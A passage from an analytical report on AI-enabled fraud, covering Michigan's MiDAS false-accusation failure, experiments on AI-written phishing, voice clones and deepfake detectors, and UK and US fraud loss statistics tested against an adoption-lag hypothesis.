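Even a superficial review would probably have caught at least some of these problems. An examiner who checked 100 of the algorithm's cases at random would have found about 85 false accusations within a few weeks. A check on the data would have found the fault described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which caused MiDAS to issue accusations based on incomplete information. Anyone who compared the income formula with an actual payslip would have seen the problem with it. Even without a review, the agency had evidence of these failures in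 the backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015 according to FOX 17 (2016).

Still, the agency had warnings, and review only works if someone has the power to act on it. CSG had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to approve, but the agency did not follow the advice. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, so not all of its advice favored caution. Charette describes internal warnings that the agency ignored. The Wisconsin Law Review quotes the vendor as claiming that the software worked as the state intended.

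In its guidance for banks, the OCC warns that people who use a model are slower to question results that favor them, so it asks for reviewers who are independent of those users. The warning fits an agency whose funds had just grown more than twentyfold.

Involving a person did not by itself prevent errors. Findings with some human involvement were still wrong 44% of the time, and the court noted that staff who made decisions used the same logic trees as the software. Charette cites a similar case at the US Veterans Administration, which automated its disability ratings. The system overestimated what veterans should receive, but staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings.

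The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Some of the people it had accused lost homes or went bankrupt. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused in January 2024. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the supervisors who ran the program owed nothing because they had not violated any clearly established law.

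Michigan harmed claimants by acting hastily, and a few years later, using the same software, it paid billions to people who may not have qualified. Both failures came from not checking how the system worked in use, and buying it faster or slower would not necessarily have prevented them.

### Which delays are worth keeping

Some of the time that institutions take is wasted. A model gets no safer while it sits for months in a validator's queue. Leaving sixteen recommendations unfinished protected nobody from fraud or false accusation. Fully reviewing every minor update also wastes time, and the 2011 guidance didn't require it. In the worked example, a bank that cut validation from nine months to three by doing the same tests faster would save $12 million on each new capability, assuming the detector works and the lobby's nine-month figure is right.

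Other delays protect people, and Michigan's experience shows roughly which ones. Claimants need a notice that reaches them and time to answer it. Someone with the authority to stop the launch needs to test a sample of real cases before the system can take anyone's money. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The ban adds to response latency because each case takes longer to handle, but it need not slow the adoption of a new detector.

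How much testing a tool needs before launch should depend on what happens when it raises an alert. If an alert prompts a phone call to the customer, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, and the bank can reasonably launch early and keep testing. If the tool locks an account or imposes a penalty, the same error rate could be disastrous. MiDAS would have been a mediocre but tolerable way to choose files for an examiner to read with an open mind. An approval process that treats both uses alike will delay tools that only prompt a call and will not test tools that impose penalties thoroughly enough.

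Other delays would remain however the rules changed. Engineers still have to connect the detector to a mainframe that may be decades old, and staff have to learn what its alerts mean. The bank also needs confirmed fraud cases to measure how well the detector works on its own customers. Estimating the share of deepfakes the detector catches to within about ten percentage points takes about 60 to 100 cases. A bank that confirms five a month would need 12 to 20 months to collect them, and by then fraudsters may well have switched to a different generator.

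Ten such banks would have enough cases in about two months if they pooled them. Getting banks to share cases is a bigger obstacle here than the length of reviews. The Bank Policy Institute says legal uncertainty discourages sharing.

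## Experiments on AI deception and the defenses available against it

Adoption lag costs money only if a working defense exists and AI makes fraud cheaper or more convincing. Experiments show fairly clearly that AI makes deception cheaper, and less clearly that it makes deception more convincing. The best detectors now do very well on test recordings, but they go out of date quickly and raise a lot of false alarms when fakes are rare.

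### AI-written phishing

Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to its recipient. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 101 volunteers from university circles, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. About 25 of them got ordinary spam, and 12% of that group clicked the link. In another group, where an AI agent looked up each person online and wrote them a personal email, 54% clicked. The click rate was also 54% for emails written by human experts, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending.

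The tie between the AI and the experts is weak evidence that their emails were equally effective. With 25 people in a group, a measured click rate of 54% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join research projects, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. It is much clearer that the AI saved labor. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per target to do the AI's job by hand, and the AI did it for roughly four cents.

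AI seems to have improved quickly to get that far. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that followed a human expert's method. (The emails and the recipients differed between the two experiments, so this is only a rough measure of progress.)

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run as part of a university's phishing training for its 7,741 staff. The researchers' software searched the web for each email address, and open-weight models turned the results into a short profile and then an email. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, with five minutes of research and two minutes of writing for each.

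| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Here the human expert was more than twice as persuasive as the AI, but got only 24 clicks from almost 12 hours of work. The AI got 330 clicks for about $100, or 30 cents each. Even at $10 an hour, the expert's clicks would have cost nearly $5 each. This fits Murphy and Stone's argument that AI matters mainly because it makes it worthwhile to attack people who previously didn't justify the labor.

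Personalization probably raised the click rate by less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Everyone who got a personalized email had public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. Among staff with public information, roughly 6% clicked on the generic emails, so personalization less than doubled the rate. The university had also warned staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have lowered all the rates, and exempted the emails from its spam filter, which should have raised them.

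More personal detail didn't always make phishing more effective. Staff with the most public information clicked on the AI's personalized emails about half as often as staff with the least, apparently because the models wrote vaguer messages when given richer profiles, though people with large public profiles may also be warier. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. The odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, but wrong or out-of-place details made people suspicious. As detail increased, workers who wouldn't click became more likely to delete the email and less likely to report it. If employees behave the way they answered in this survey, security teams will hear about fewer of the attacks that work best.

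None of these trials measured losses. After a click, a fraudster still has to get a password or a payment, pass the bank's checks and cash out, and nobody knows how many of those 330 clicks would have led to a theft. The trials also used models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the human expert's lead may have since shrunk or disappeared.

### Cloned voices

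Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service, ElevenLabs, using two short recordings of each. They played clips to 604 listeners, about half of whom heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, these listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes only 11% of the time. The remaining listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They recognized 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real, where guessing would give 50%.

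*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with 50 British listeners, who called 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human. In a repeat with 50 others, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners found it much easier to spot AI voices that did not imitate a particular person. However, the researchers had removed breaths and stutters from all the clips, which may have taken away clues that listeners would normally have.

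People may be getting worse at recognizing real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game and compared them with judgments from a 2021 version. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, even though the newer game used far more modern voices. But accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The players chose to take part and were mostly young, so they may not resemble bank staff. If bank staff do perform similarly, a call center that tells its employees to listen for fakes will challenge more genuine customers than it would have in 2021 without catching more fraudsters.

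*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), which used the openings of scam calls, reports the worst result. Its listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the study had only 22 listeners and four voices (two human and two AI), so the result may depend heavily on those particular recordings.

These percentages are hard to convert into a success rate for voice scams. Listeners in the real-or-fake tests knew that some voices were artificial, while a victim gets no such hint and is probably frightened or in a hurry. On the other hand, a victim may know the imitated voice well, and a clone in a live call has to answer questions. Some banks also accept a customer's voice as a login, but software judges the voice, so tests on human listeners are of little use for estimating how often a clone would be accepted.

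### A week of conversation with an AI

Gressel and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a romance scam. They had 22 people chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, a human and an AI agent. The participants thought both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people agreed when the AI asked, and four agreed when the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

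With so few people, the difference could be partly luck. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap this large would still appear between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many participants installed both apps. The partners also recommended different apps, the AI a productivity app and the human a puzzle game. The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and did this as part of their regular jobs, so an experienced scammer might have done better.

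Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings, so the experiment is better evidence about the Line, the trust-building stage, than about the final extraction of money. To take over the Line, the AI only needs to perform almost as well as a person and cost less than forced labor.

### Detectors in the laboratory and outside it

The most encouraging result for defenders comes from Heiding and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The researchers' own tool and prompts had also produced about 300 of the phishing emails, and criminals' emails will be more varied. If the result holds up, email providers are better placed than banks to use it.

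Detecting deepfakes has proved harder. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) is a collection of fakes that circulated on social media or that users of a detection service submitted in 2024, with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. It scores detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks, so a detector that had scored near 1 would do little better than guessing.

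Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. The gap between commercial and open-source tools was partly due to how carefully the open-source ones had been tuned. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that better tuning raised a simple open-source detector to 81% accuracy on this benchmark, close to the leading commercial tool's 82%.

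*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that sells detectors, summarizes two newer tests of audio detectors with equally discouraging results. Both use the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. Eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40% to 50% on social-media fakes in 14 languages, and a set of baseline detectors had rates of 38% to 56% on re-recorded speech. Guessing would give a rate of 50%, so a bank would gain almost nothing from installing any of these detectors unchanged.

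The best commercial products do much better. On the October 2026 leaderboard run by the testing company Podonos, the top audio detectors made three errors in 4,524 files, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). The winner wrote that paper, but the leaderboard is independent. The best commercial audio detector on the 2024 collection was right only 89% of the time. The two tests use different recordings, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress, but treating 89% as the current limit would be a mistake.

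Audio deepfakes are still harder to detect in a live phone call than in a recording. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most detectors analyze a complete recording, whereas a bank has to decide while the caller is still talking. A detector that gives an accurate result after the call can still help if the bank is holding the payment.

### How quickly detectors go out of date

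Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, trained a detector on one set of deepfake videos and tested it on another, made with tools about six months newer. The share of fakes it caught fell from 98.7% to 64.2%. When they trained the same kind of detector on the newer fakes, it caught 99.2% of them. The new fakes were therefore still detectable, but only to a detector that had seen similar ones. (Some of the drop may have other causes, because the newer set showed different people and included a type of fake that the older set lacked.)

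However, the detector retrained on the newer set wrongly flagged 24% of the genuine videos in the older one. A bank that installs every update without testing it could suddenly start rejecting a quarter of some group of honest customers, so it has good reason to test updates. But if a bank takes nine months to approve each update, its detector will always be at least nine months old. Adoption lag therefore delays the defense and also makes it less effective once it arrives. The worked example left out this second effect.

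*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) models this decay for detectors of AI-made images. A detector's edge over guessing shrinks by a constant factor with each new generation of image tools:

AUC after k generations = 0.5 + initial edge × (decay factor)^k

Suppose the initial edge is 0.4 and the decay factor is 0.5. The detector's AUC falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after one generation, 0.6 after two and 0.55 after three. In the paper's own experiments, even the best training method did no better than guessing after three steps if nobody updated the detector.

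A bank can't use either paper to predict how long its detector will stay accurate. The steps in the model don't correspond to months, and the six-month figure comes from one kind of detector and two sets of videos. A vendor with a broader collection of fakes may do much better. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), by the developers of a detection system, argues for constant updating and cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes as further evidence of the gap between laboratory and real-world accuracy. How long a detector lasts also depends on which tools criminals adopt next, and experiments on existing fakes can't show that.

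### False alarms when fakes are rare

Suppose a bank runs a voice detector on a million calls, of which 1 in 10,000 is fake. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine calls. It therefore catches 90 of the 100 fake calls and flags 19,998 of the 999,900 genuine ones. The bank gets about 222 false alarms for each fake it catches, so an employee who checks a flagged call will find a genuine customer more than 99% of the time.

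The same arithmetic works for the error rates in the experiments, if we assume that fakes are equally rare.

| Detector | Fakes caught out of 100 | Genuine callers or videos flagged | False alarms per fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human listener, cloned voices | 61 | about 326,000 | about 5,400 |
| Video detector, six months out of date | 64 | about 42,400 | 660 |
| The detector in the example | 90 | 19,998 | 222 |
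| Video detector trained on the latest fakes | 99 | about 2,800 | 28 |
| Leading audio detector, October 2026 | 100 | about 1,000 | 10 |

Even the leading audio detector would raise ten false alarms for each fake, although this estimate is imprecise because the false-alarm rate is based on only three errors. That many false alarms is still manageable, since Mellon Bank's staff made about thirty calls for each card fraud they found.

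A bank can reduce false alarms more by choosing which calls to check than by buying a slightly better detector. If it checks only requests to send large sums to new accounts, and 1 in 100 of those calls is fake, the detector in the example raises 2.2 false alarms for every fake it catches. Without that selection, staff would spend about 1,000 hours calling back all 20,000 flagged customers, at three minutes each.

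### Warnings, training and call-backs

There is only weak evidence that people can learn to recognize AI deception, which would let institutions protect them without buying a detector. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the right answer after every clip, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who played more than 15. Some of that rise may reflect who kept playing rather than learning. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short training session changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them.

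Warnings about phishing may work better against crude messages than personal ones. In Czybik and colleagues' university trial, all the staff received an advance warning, and about 4% clicked on the generic emails while about 10% clicked on the personalized ones. The rate for generic emails was lower than the 5% to 7% recorded in two exercises in 2024. The researchers suggest that staff had become more aware, but also that more of them may have been on vacation. Because everyone got the warning, the trial can't show how much difference it made.

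*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) comes closer to testing scam warnings. AI phone bots called volunteers who were playing company employees and held sensitive information. Each new group of volunteers got stronger warnings about revealing such information to unfamiliar callers. According to the paper, the bots extracted the information "at substantial rates". However, the volunteers were protecting an imaginary company's secrets and might have been more careful with their own money.

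All of these warnings came before the scammer made contact. A bank's warning usually comes at the moment of payment, when the victim of a romance scam may have trusted the scammer for weeks. To test whether a warning at that point helps, a bank could randomly assign customers who make risky payments to see a standard warning, get a phone call or wait a day, then compare the groups' confirmed losses a year later. National rules on payment delays offer less controlled evidence on the same question.

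Some defenses don't depend on anyone recognizing a fake. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the university trial, recommends that organizations assume personalized phishing will compromise some accounts and limit what an intruder can do with them. A bank can also call a customer back on a number already on file. This tests whether the caller controls the customer's phone, so better voice clones don't make it obsolete, and the bank can introduce it without validating a model. The callback fails if the fraudster has taken over the phone number, and like a payee check, it does little against a malicious payee.

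## What fraud loss statistics show

If AI-enabled fraud succeeds because institutions are slow to adopt new defenses, losses should grow fastest where a thief has to get past an institution's outdated checks, for instance by opening an account with a forged document or getting into one by phone with a cloned voice. Losses should grow more slowly where the account holder willingly makes the payment, because newer bank software does less to prevent that. British statistics, which separate authorized from unauthorized fraud, allow a rough test of this prediction and mostly contradict it.

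### British losses by type of fraud

UK Finance publishes the losses from each type of fraud. AI could plausibly help with all five of the types below.

| Type of fraud | How AI could help | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone banking fraud | Cloned voices | £16.7m | £7.9m | Down 53% |
| Card accounts opened in someone else's name | Forged documents and faces | £19.5m | £16.1m | Down 17% |
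| Takeover of existing card accounts | Cloned voices, personalized phishing | £42.0m | £37.8m | Down 10% |
| Romance scams | Scam conversations | £31.8m | £39.2m | Up 23% |
| Investment scams | Scam conversations, fake endorsements | £158.1m | £221.5m | Up 40% |

Losses fell for types of fraud in which the thief has to fool the bank or card issuer, but rose for those in which the victim sends the money. The drop in telephone banking fraud is the most surprising, because voice clones were already good enough to fool most listeners. UK Finance partly credits software that recognizes customers' voices, but adds that fewer people now bank by phone. There were also fewer than 3,000 cases in 2025, so a few large thefts could noticeably change total losses.

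Total UK losses from unauthorized fraud fell 5% to £703.4 million in 2025, while losses from authorized push payment (APP) fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million. In the first half of 2026, unauthorized losses fell 2% from a year earlier, to £343.5 million, and APP losses rose 22% to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

The total for unauthorized fraud is a rough measure of how often banks' checks fail, because cards account for about 85% of it and many card thieves succeed by tricking the customer into revealing a passcode. The narrower fraud types in the table are therefore more informative.

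Some newer evidence fits the prediction better. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports figures from Cifas, the non-profit that runs Britain's National Fraud Database. In the first half of 2026, identity fraud cases rose 9% from a year earlier to nearly 130,000, and account takeovers rose 5% to nearly 40,000. Unauthorized SIM swaps rose fivefold to 4,109. In a SIM swap, a thief gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, and then receives the passcodes that the bank sends to the victim. The institutional check that fails in these cases is the phone company's rather than the bank's.

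UK Finance recorded 11% more unauthorized fraud cases in 2025, even though the money lost declined. Cifas's filings for "false identity" fell 35%, mainly in banking and telecoms, where invented people with AI-made documents should turn up. However, Cifas still reports growing concern about synthetic identities, and undetected fakes would not appear in its database.

### Whether banks' defenses improved

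Unauthorized losses could have fallen simply because criminals tried less. UK Finance also publishes the value of the unauthorized fraud that banks prevented, so adding the two gives the amount attempted:

attempted fraud = prevented fraud + losses

For 2024, this is £1,509.8 million + £744.2 million = £2,254.0 million. For 2025, it is £1,680.9 million + £703.4 million = £2,384.3 million.

| Year | Attempted | Prevented | Lost | Share prevented |
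|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £1,895m | £1,168m | £727m | 62% |
| 2023 | £1,961m | £1,252m | £709m | 64% |
| 2024 | £2,254m | £1,510m | £744m | 67% |
| 2025 | £2,384m | £1,681m | £703m | 70% |

Fraud attempts rose 6% in 2025, but losses fell. If banks had stopped the same share of attempted fraud as in 2024, thieves would have taken about £787 million, or £84 million more than they did. The share that banks stopped rose in every channel, from 67% to 69% for cards, from 65% to 70% for remote banking, and from 87% to 96% for checks.

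In the three years after ChatGPT's release, attempted unauthorized fraud grew by about a quarter, and banks stopped a larger share of it each year. The 2025 share was the highest in the ten years the tables cover.

The share of fraud prevented is an imperfect measure of defense because it may depend on how banks count attempts. If a bot tries one stolen card at ten shops, a bank might record ten prevented frauds. Criminals who use AI to make many more clumsy attempts could then raise the share even if the bank's defenses hadn't improved. But card fraud losses as a proportion of card spending, which don't depend on how banks count attempts, fell by 5% in 2025 and were about a third lower than in 2016.

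The improvement may have leveled off since. Banks prevented £810.5 million in the first half of 2026, which is still about 70% of the amount attempted. A year earlier they had prevented £870 million, also 70%, according to a UK Finance announcement. Attempts therefore seem to have fallen by roughly 5% to 7%. (The range is wide because UK Finance revises past figures.)

Criminals still stole £703 million in 2025, and banks that were slow to update their checks might have lost less had they acted sooner. The published totals combine all the banks, so they can't show whether early adopters lost less than late ones. But they are evidence against the stronger claim that AI is letting criminals outpace British banks' own checks.

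The clearest sign of adoption lag in the British tables is in counterfeit card fraud, which does not involve AI. Criminals copy the magnetic stripe of a British card and use the copy abroad, typically in countries that have not yet adopted chip and PIN. As more countries adopted it, losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. The remaining fraud is concentrated in countries without chip and PIN, as the fourth condition of the hypothesis requires. None of the AI-related categories allows such a clear comparison.

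### Where authorized losses grew

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the bank has more to check when a criminal redirects a payment meant for someone else than when the victim intends to pay the criminal. Losses from these two types of fraud have moved in opposite directions.

| APP losses | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection | £241m | £198m | £160m | £139m |
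| Malicious payee | £245m | £262m | £324m | £437m |

Malicious redirection includes scams in which a criminal poses as the bank, the police or the victim's boss. Voice cloning should make all of these easier. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell 18% in 2025 to £55.5 million, the lowest on record. Losses to "CEO fraud", in which a fake boss orders an employee to pay, fell by half to £5.6 million. There were only 197 such cases, so one successful deepfake call to a large company could reverse the trend.

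Some criminals may have switched from redirecting payments to selling fake investments. This can't explain much of the 2025 increase in malicious payee losses, which grew by £113 million while redirection losses fell by £21 million. Even if the entire £21 million had shifted to malicious payee fraud, it would account for less than a fifth of the growth.

The fastest growth was in the scams that banks have the weakest tools to stop. It's unclear how much of these losses even the best available defense would have prevented, so adoption lag explains them poorly.

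UK Finance publishes no figure for prevented APP fraud, so the share that banks stop is unknown. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, says in its foreword to the UK Finance report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose 62% in 2025. Confirmed APP cases rose only 7%. BioCatch's software may well count attempts that a bank would never record as cases. If the two figures did count the same thing, banks would have stopped a much larger share of scams than the year before.

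Banks are right that most APP fraud starts outside banking, but online platforms' share looks about half as large when measured by losses rather than cases. The two-thirds of APP cases that began online in 2025 were mostly small purchase scams and made up only 32% of losses. Scams that began with a call or text made up another 28%. The origin of a further 24% was not established, up from 4% in 2022. The data also rely on what victims remember.

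The timing of the growth fits fairly well with AI as a cause. Investment scam losses fell to £107.8 million in 2023, then rose 47% in 2024, as language models became routine in the scam compounds, and a further 40% in 2025. But these losses had also reached £171.7 million in 2021, before language models were common in the compounds, and romance scam cases have risen every year since 2020. Firms that handle open banking payments, which customers make through a third-party app or website, told Open Banking Limited that fraud was becoming more sophisticated rather than changing fundamentally.

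### American losses and the AI label

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* tries to measure AI's role directly. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of those complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and their losses came to $893 million, about 4% of total losses.

| Type of crime | All losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
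|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Tech support scams | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| Identity theft | $186m | $1.6m | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

(In business email compromise, a criminal sends payment instructions that appear to come from an executive or a supplier.)

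Taken at face value, these figures also count against the hypothesis. Investment fraud, in which victims send the money themselves, makes up 71% of the losses linked to AI, while identity theft, in which an institution accepts an impostor, makes up 0.2%.

A complaint gets the AI label only if the victim knew or suspected that AI was involved. Someone who watched a celebrity endorse a fake fund may find out later that the video was a deepfake, but a person who texted with a scammer for two months probably can't tell that ChatGPT wrote half the messages. A victim of identity theft never deals with the thief and can't know whether a bank accepted a computer-generated face. The label therefore probably misses the most AI use in the frauds where a bank's outdated checks would matter.

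The FBI agrees that victims often fail to notice AI, and argues that the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams demonstrates this. But the gap would be just as wide if most scammers used no AI. Gressel and colleagues' interviews provide better evidence, since every insider asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to organized groups in Southeast Asia. If most of those groups work as the insiders described, AI played some part in several billion dollars of losses, many times what victims reported.

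AI may not have caused those losses, because the compounds were stealing large sums before they adopted it. If ChatGPT mostly lets a gang reach the same victims with fewer workers, AI has a role in nearly all of the gang's income but has added little to it. The figure that matters for the offense-defense balance is the money victims would have kept if scammers had no AI. It could be more or less than $893 million, and complaint forms can't capture it.

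The label can also include fraud committed without AI. The FBI applies it to complaints with "AI-related information", which might include complaints about a fake fund that claims to trade with AI, even if the people behind it wrote every message themselves.

The FBI did not label losses as AI-related before 2025, so nobody can yet say whether they are rising. The 2026 figure will be hard to interpret too, because victims may have learned to look for AI and mention it. Changes in reporting also affected Cifas's figures, where cases of money muling rose 69% in the first half of 2026, partly because Cifas had introduced a new reason for filing them in 2025.

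The American data do not clearly separate authorized from unauthorized fraud as the British data do, and they look less reassuring for banks. Among victims aged 60 and over, the only group for which the FBI gives three years of losses by type, investment fraud losses rose 92% in 2025, identity theft losses rose 71%, and credit card and check fraud losses rose 113%. Identity theft, card and check losses were small, about $120 million together compared with $3.5 billion for investment fraud, and the FBI sees only a fraction of this fraud because people tend to report a stolen card to their bank instead. Even so, unauthorized fraud may not be falling everywhere the way it is in Britain.

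The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, keeps separate figures. According to Fortune (2026), the FTC found in 2025 that consumers had lost more than $12.5 billion to fraud, up 25%, while the number of reports held steady, so losses per report rose by about a quarter. That could mean scams became more persuasive, or that the mix shifted toward investment scams, where people lose the most. Adding the FTC and FBI totals together could count some losses twice, because a victim can report to both.

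### Other reasons for losses to change

Changes in how fraud is reported can outweigh any real change in how much fraud occurs. The FBI received 2,856 complaints of phishing and spoofing from people aged 60 and over in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025. Phishing may have grown, but a seventeenfold rise in two years suggests that people also changed how they report it, or that the FBI changed how it sorts complaints.

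Cryptocurrency is another possible explanation for the growth in losses, since it was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half of the total. It can't explain that year's growth on its own, because losses involving cryptocurrency rose 22% while the remaining losses rose about 30%. Cryptocurrency may matter more because it affects who can stop a scam. A victim often moves money to an account in their own name at a cryptocurrency exchange and sends it on from there, so the bank sees a customer paying themselves, and a newer deepfake detector wouldn't help it recognize the scam.

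Some of the most expensive scams need very little technology. In gold courier scams, the victim hands cash or precious metals to someone who comes to collect them. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about these scams in 2025, but victims reported losing $312 million, equal to more than a third of the losses in all complaints that mentioned AI.

Faster payments make scams easier to complete because they leave the bank less time to respond. In Britain, the Faster Payments system carried £461 million of the £576 million lost to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2025, and accounted for 83% of the year's increase. People also use the system for a great many ordinary payments, but the fraud tables don't count them, so they can't show whether payments became riskier or just more common. The same problem affects mobile banking, where unauthorized cases rose 21% in 2025 and, according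 to UK Finance, have tracked growth in use.

Refund rules also affect the figures. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of APP fraud, which gives people a stronger reason to report small losses. The rules don't cover international transfers or transfers within the same bank. The consumer group Which? sees sharp growth in both as a sign of the "growing sophistication of AI-driven scams".

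The tables show that losses grew but not why. APP losses through international transfers rose 40% in 2025 to £69.6 million. They had nearly doubled the year before, when the new rules applied for only the last three months, so the rules can't be the whole cause. Losses through transfers within the same bank reached only £9.2 million. Fraudsters might prefer these routes because banks check them less carefully or because money sent abroad is harder to recover. Either reason would apply with or without AI.

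### Headlines and forecasts

Articles about AI-enabled fraud often cite totals that cover every kind of fraud. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) puts the full £1.28 billion that Britain lost to payment fraud in 2025 under a headline about deepfakes. That total comes from UK Finance, which has no category for AI. It includes £110 million from lost and stolen cards, many of which thieves took by distracting the owner or fitting a device to a cash machine.

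The most widely quoted forecast contains inconsistent figures. Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* (2024) reports that generative AI could enable fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The stated growth rate is 32% a year, but that would bring losses to only about $37 billion, and reaching $40 billion would take about 34%.

The $40 billion forecast starts from a total that includes scams with no AI in them, though many readers will take it to be losses from AI fraud. Equipment Finance News reports that a Deloitte principal put the starting figure at $12.5 billion and described it as fraud losses in the United States as a whole.

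Deloitte says it made the forecast by scoring each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks on how much generative AI might increase the risk. It then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, drawing on past trends and the opinions of its own fraud specialists. This is a reasonable way to organize expert judgment, but it assumes AI's effect on losses rather than measuring it. Deloitte also says that fraud could cost "as much as" $40 billion, but others often leave out that qualification when they quote the number.

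The forecast looks accurate so far. Growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion would give losses of $16.2 billion in 2024 and $21.4 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025.

The growth in reported fraud losses is very weak evidence about AI's effect, because losses were growing even faster before criminals had much use for AI. The FBI's total for reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year. From 2022 to 2025, it rose about 27% a year. Extending the trend in 2023, without considering generative AI, could have produced a forecast at least as high as Deloitte's. Growth might have slowed further without AI, but the totals aren't enough to confirm that.

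Deloitte's forecasts depend heavily on the choice of data and scenario. In a second forecast, it used 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories and estimated that American APP losses would grow from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion by 2028 in its baseline scenario. That is about 16% a year, half the rate in the better-known forecast, even though British losses have grown fastest in APP fraud.

The FBI's total would have to grow 38% a year in 2026 and 2027 to reach the $40 billion forecast. At the 2025 growth rate of 26%, it would reach about $33 billion. A bank would learn little from either total about how quickly to replace its identity checks, because both consist mostly of payments that victims made themselves.

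## Case reports of slow and fast adoption

National loss figures combine institutions that updated their defenses early with those that updated them late. Individual cases are less representative, but some include dates, so they can be checked against the four conditions of the hypothesis: attackers adopt sooner, a working defense exists, the institution is the party able to deploy it, and losses rise more where that defense is missing.

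### Voice login at banks

A bank's voice login software compares a caller's speech with a stored voiceprint, a mathematical description of the customer's voice. The American brokerage Schwab was offering voice login by 2014, with the passphrase "At Schwab, my voice is my password". It already warned that riskier transactions might require a PIN as well.

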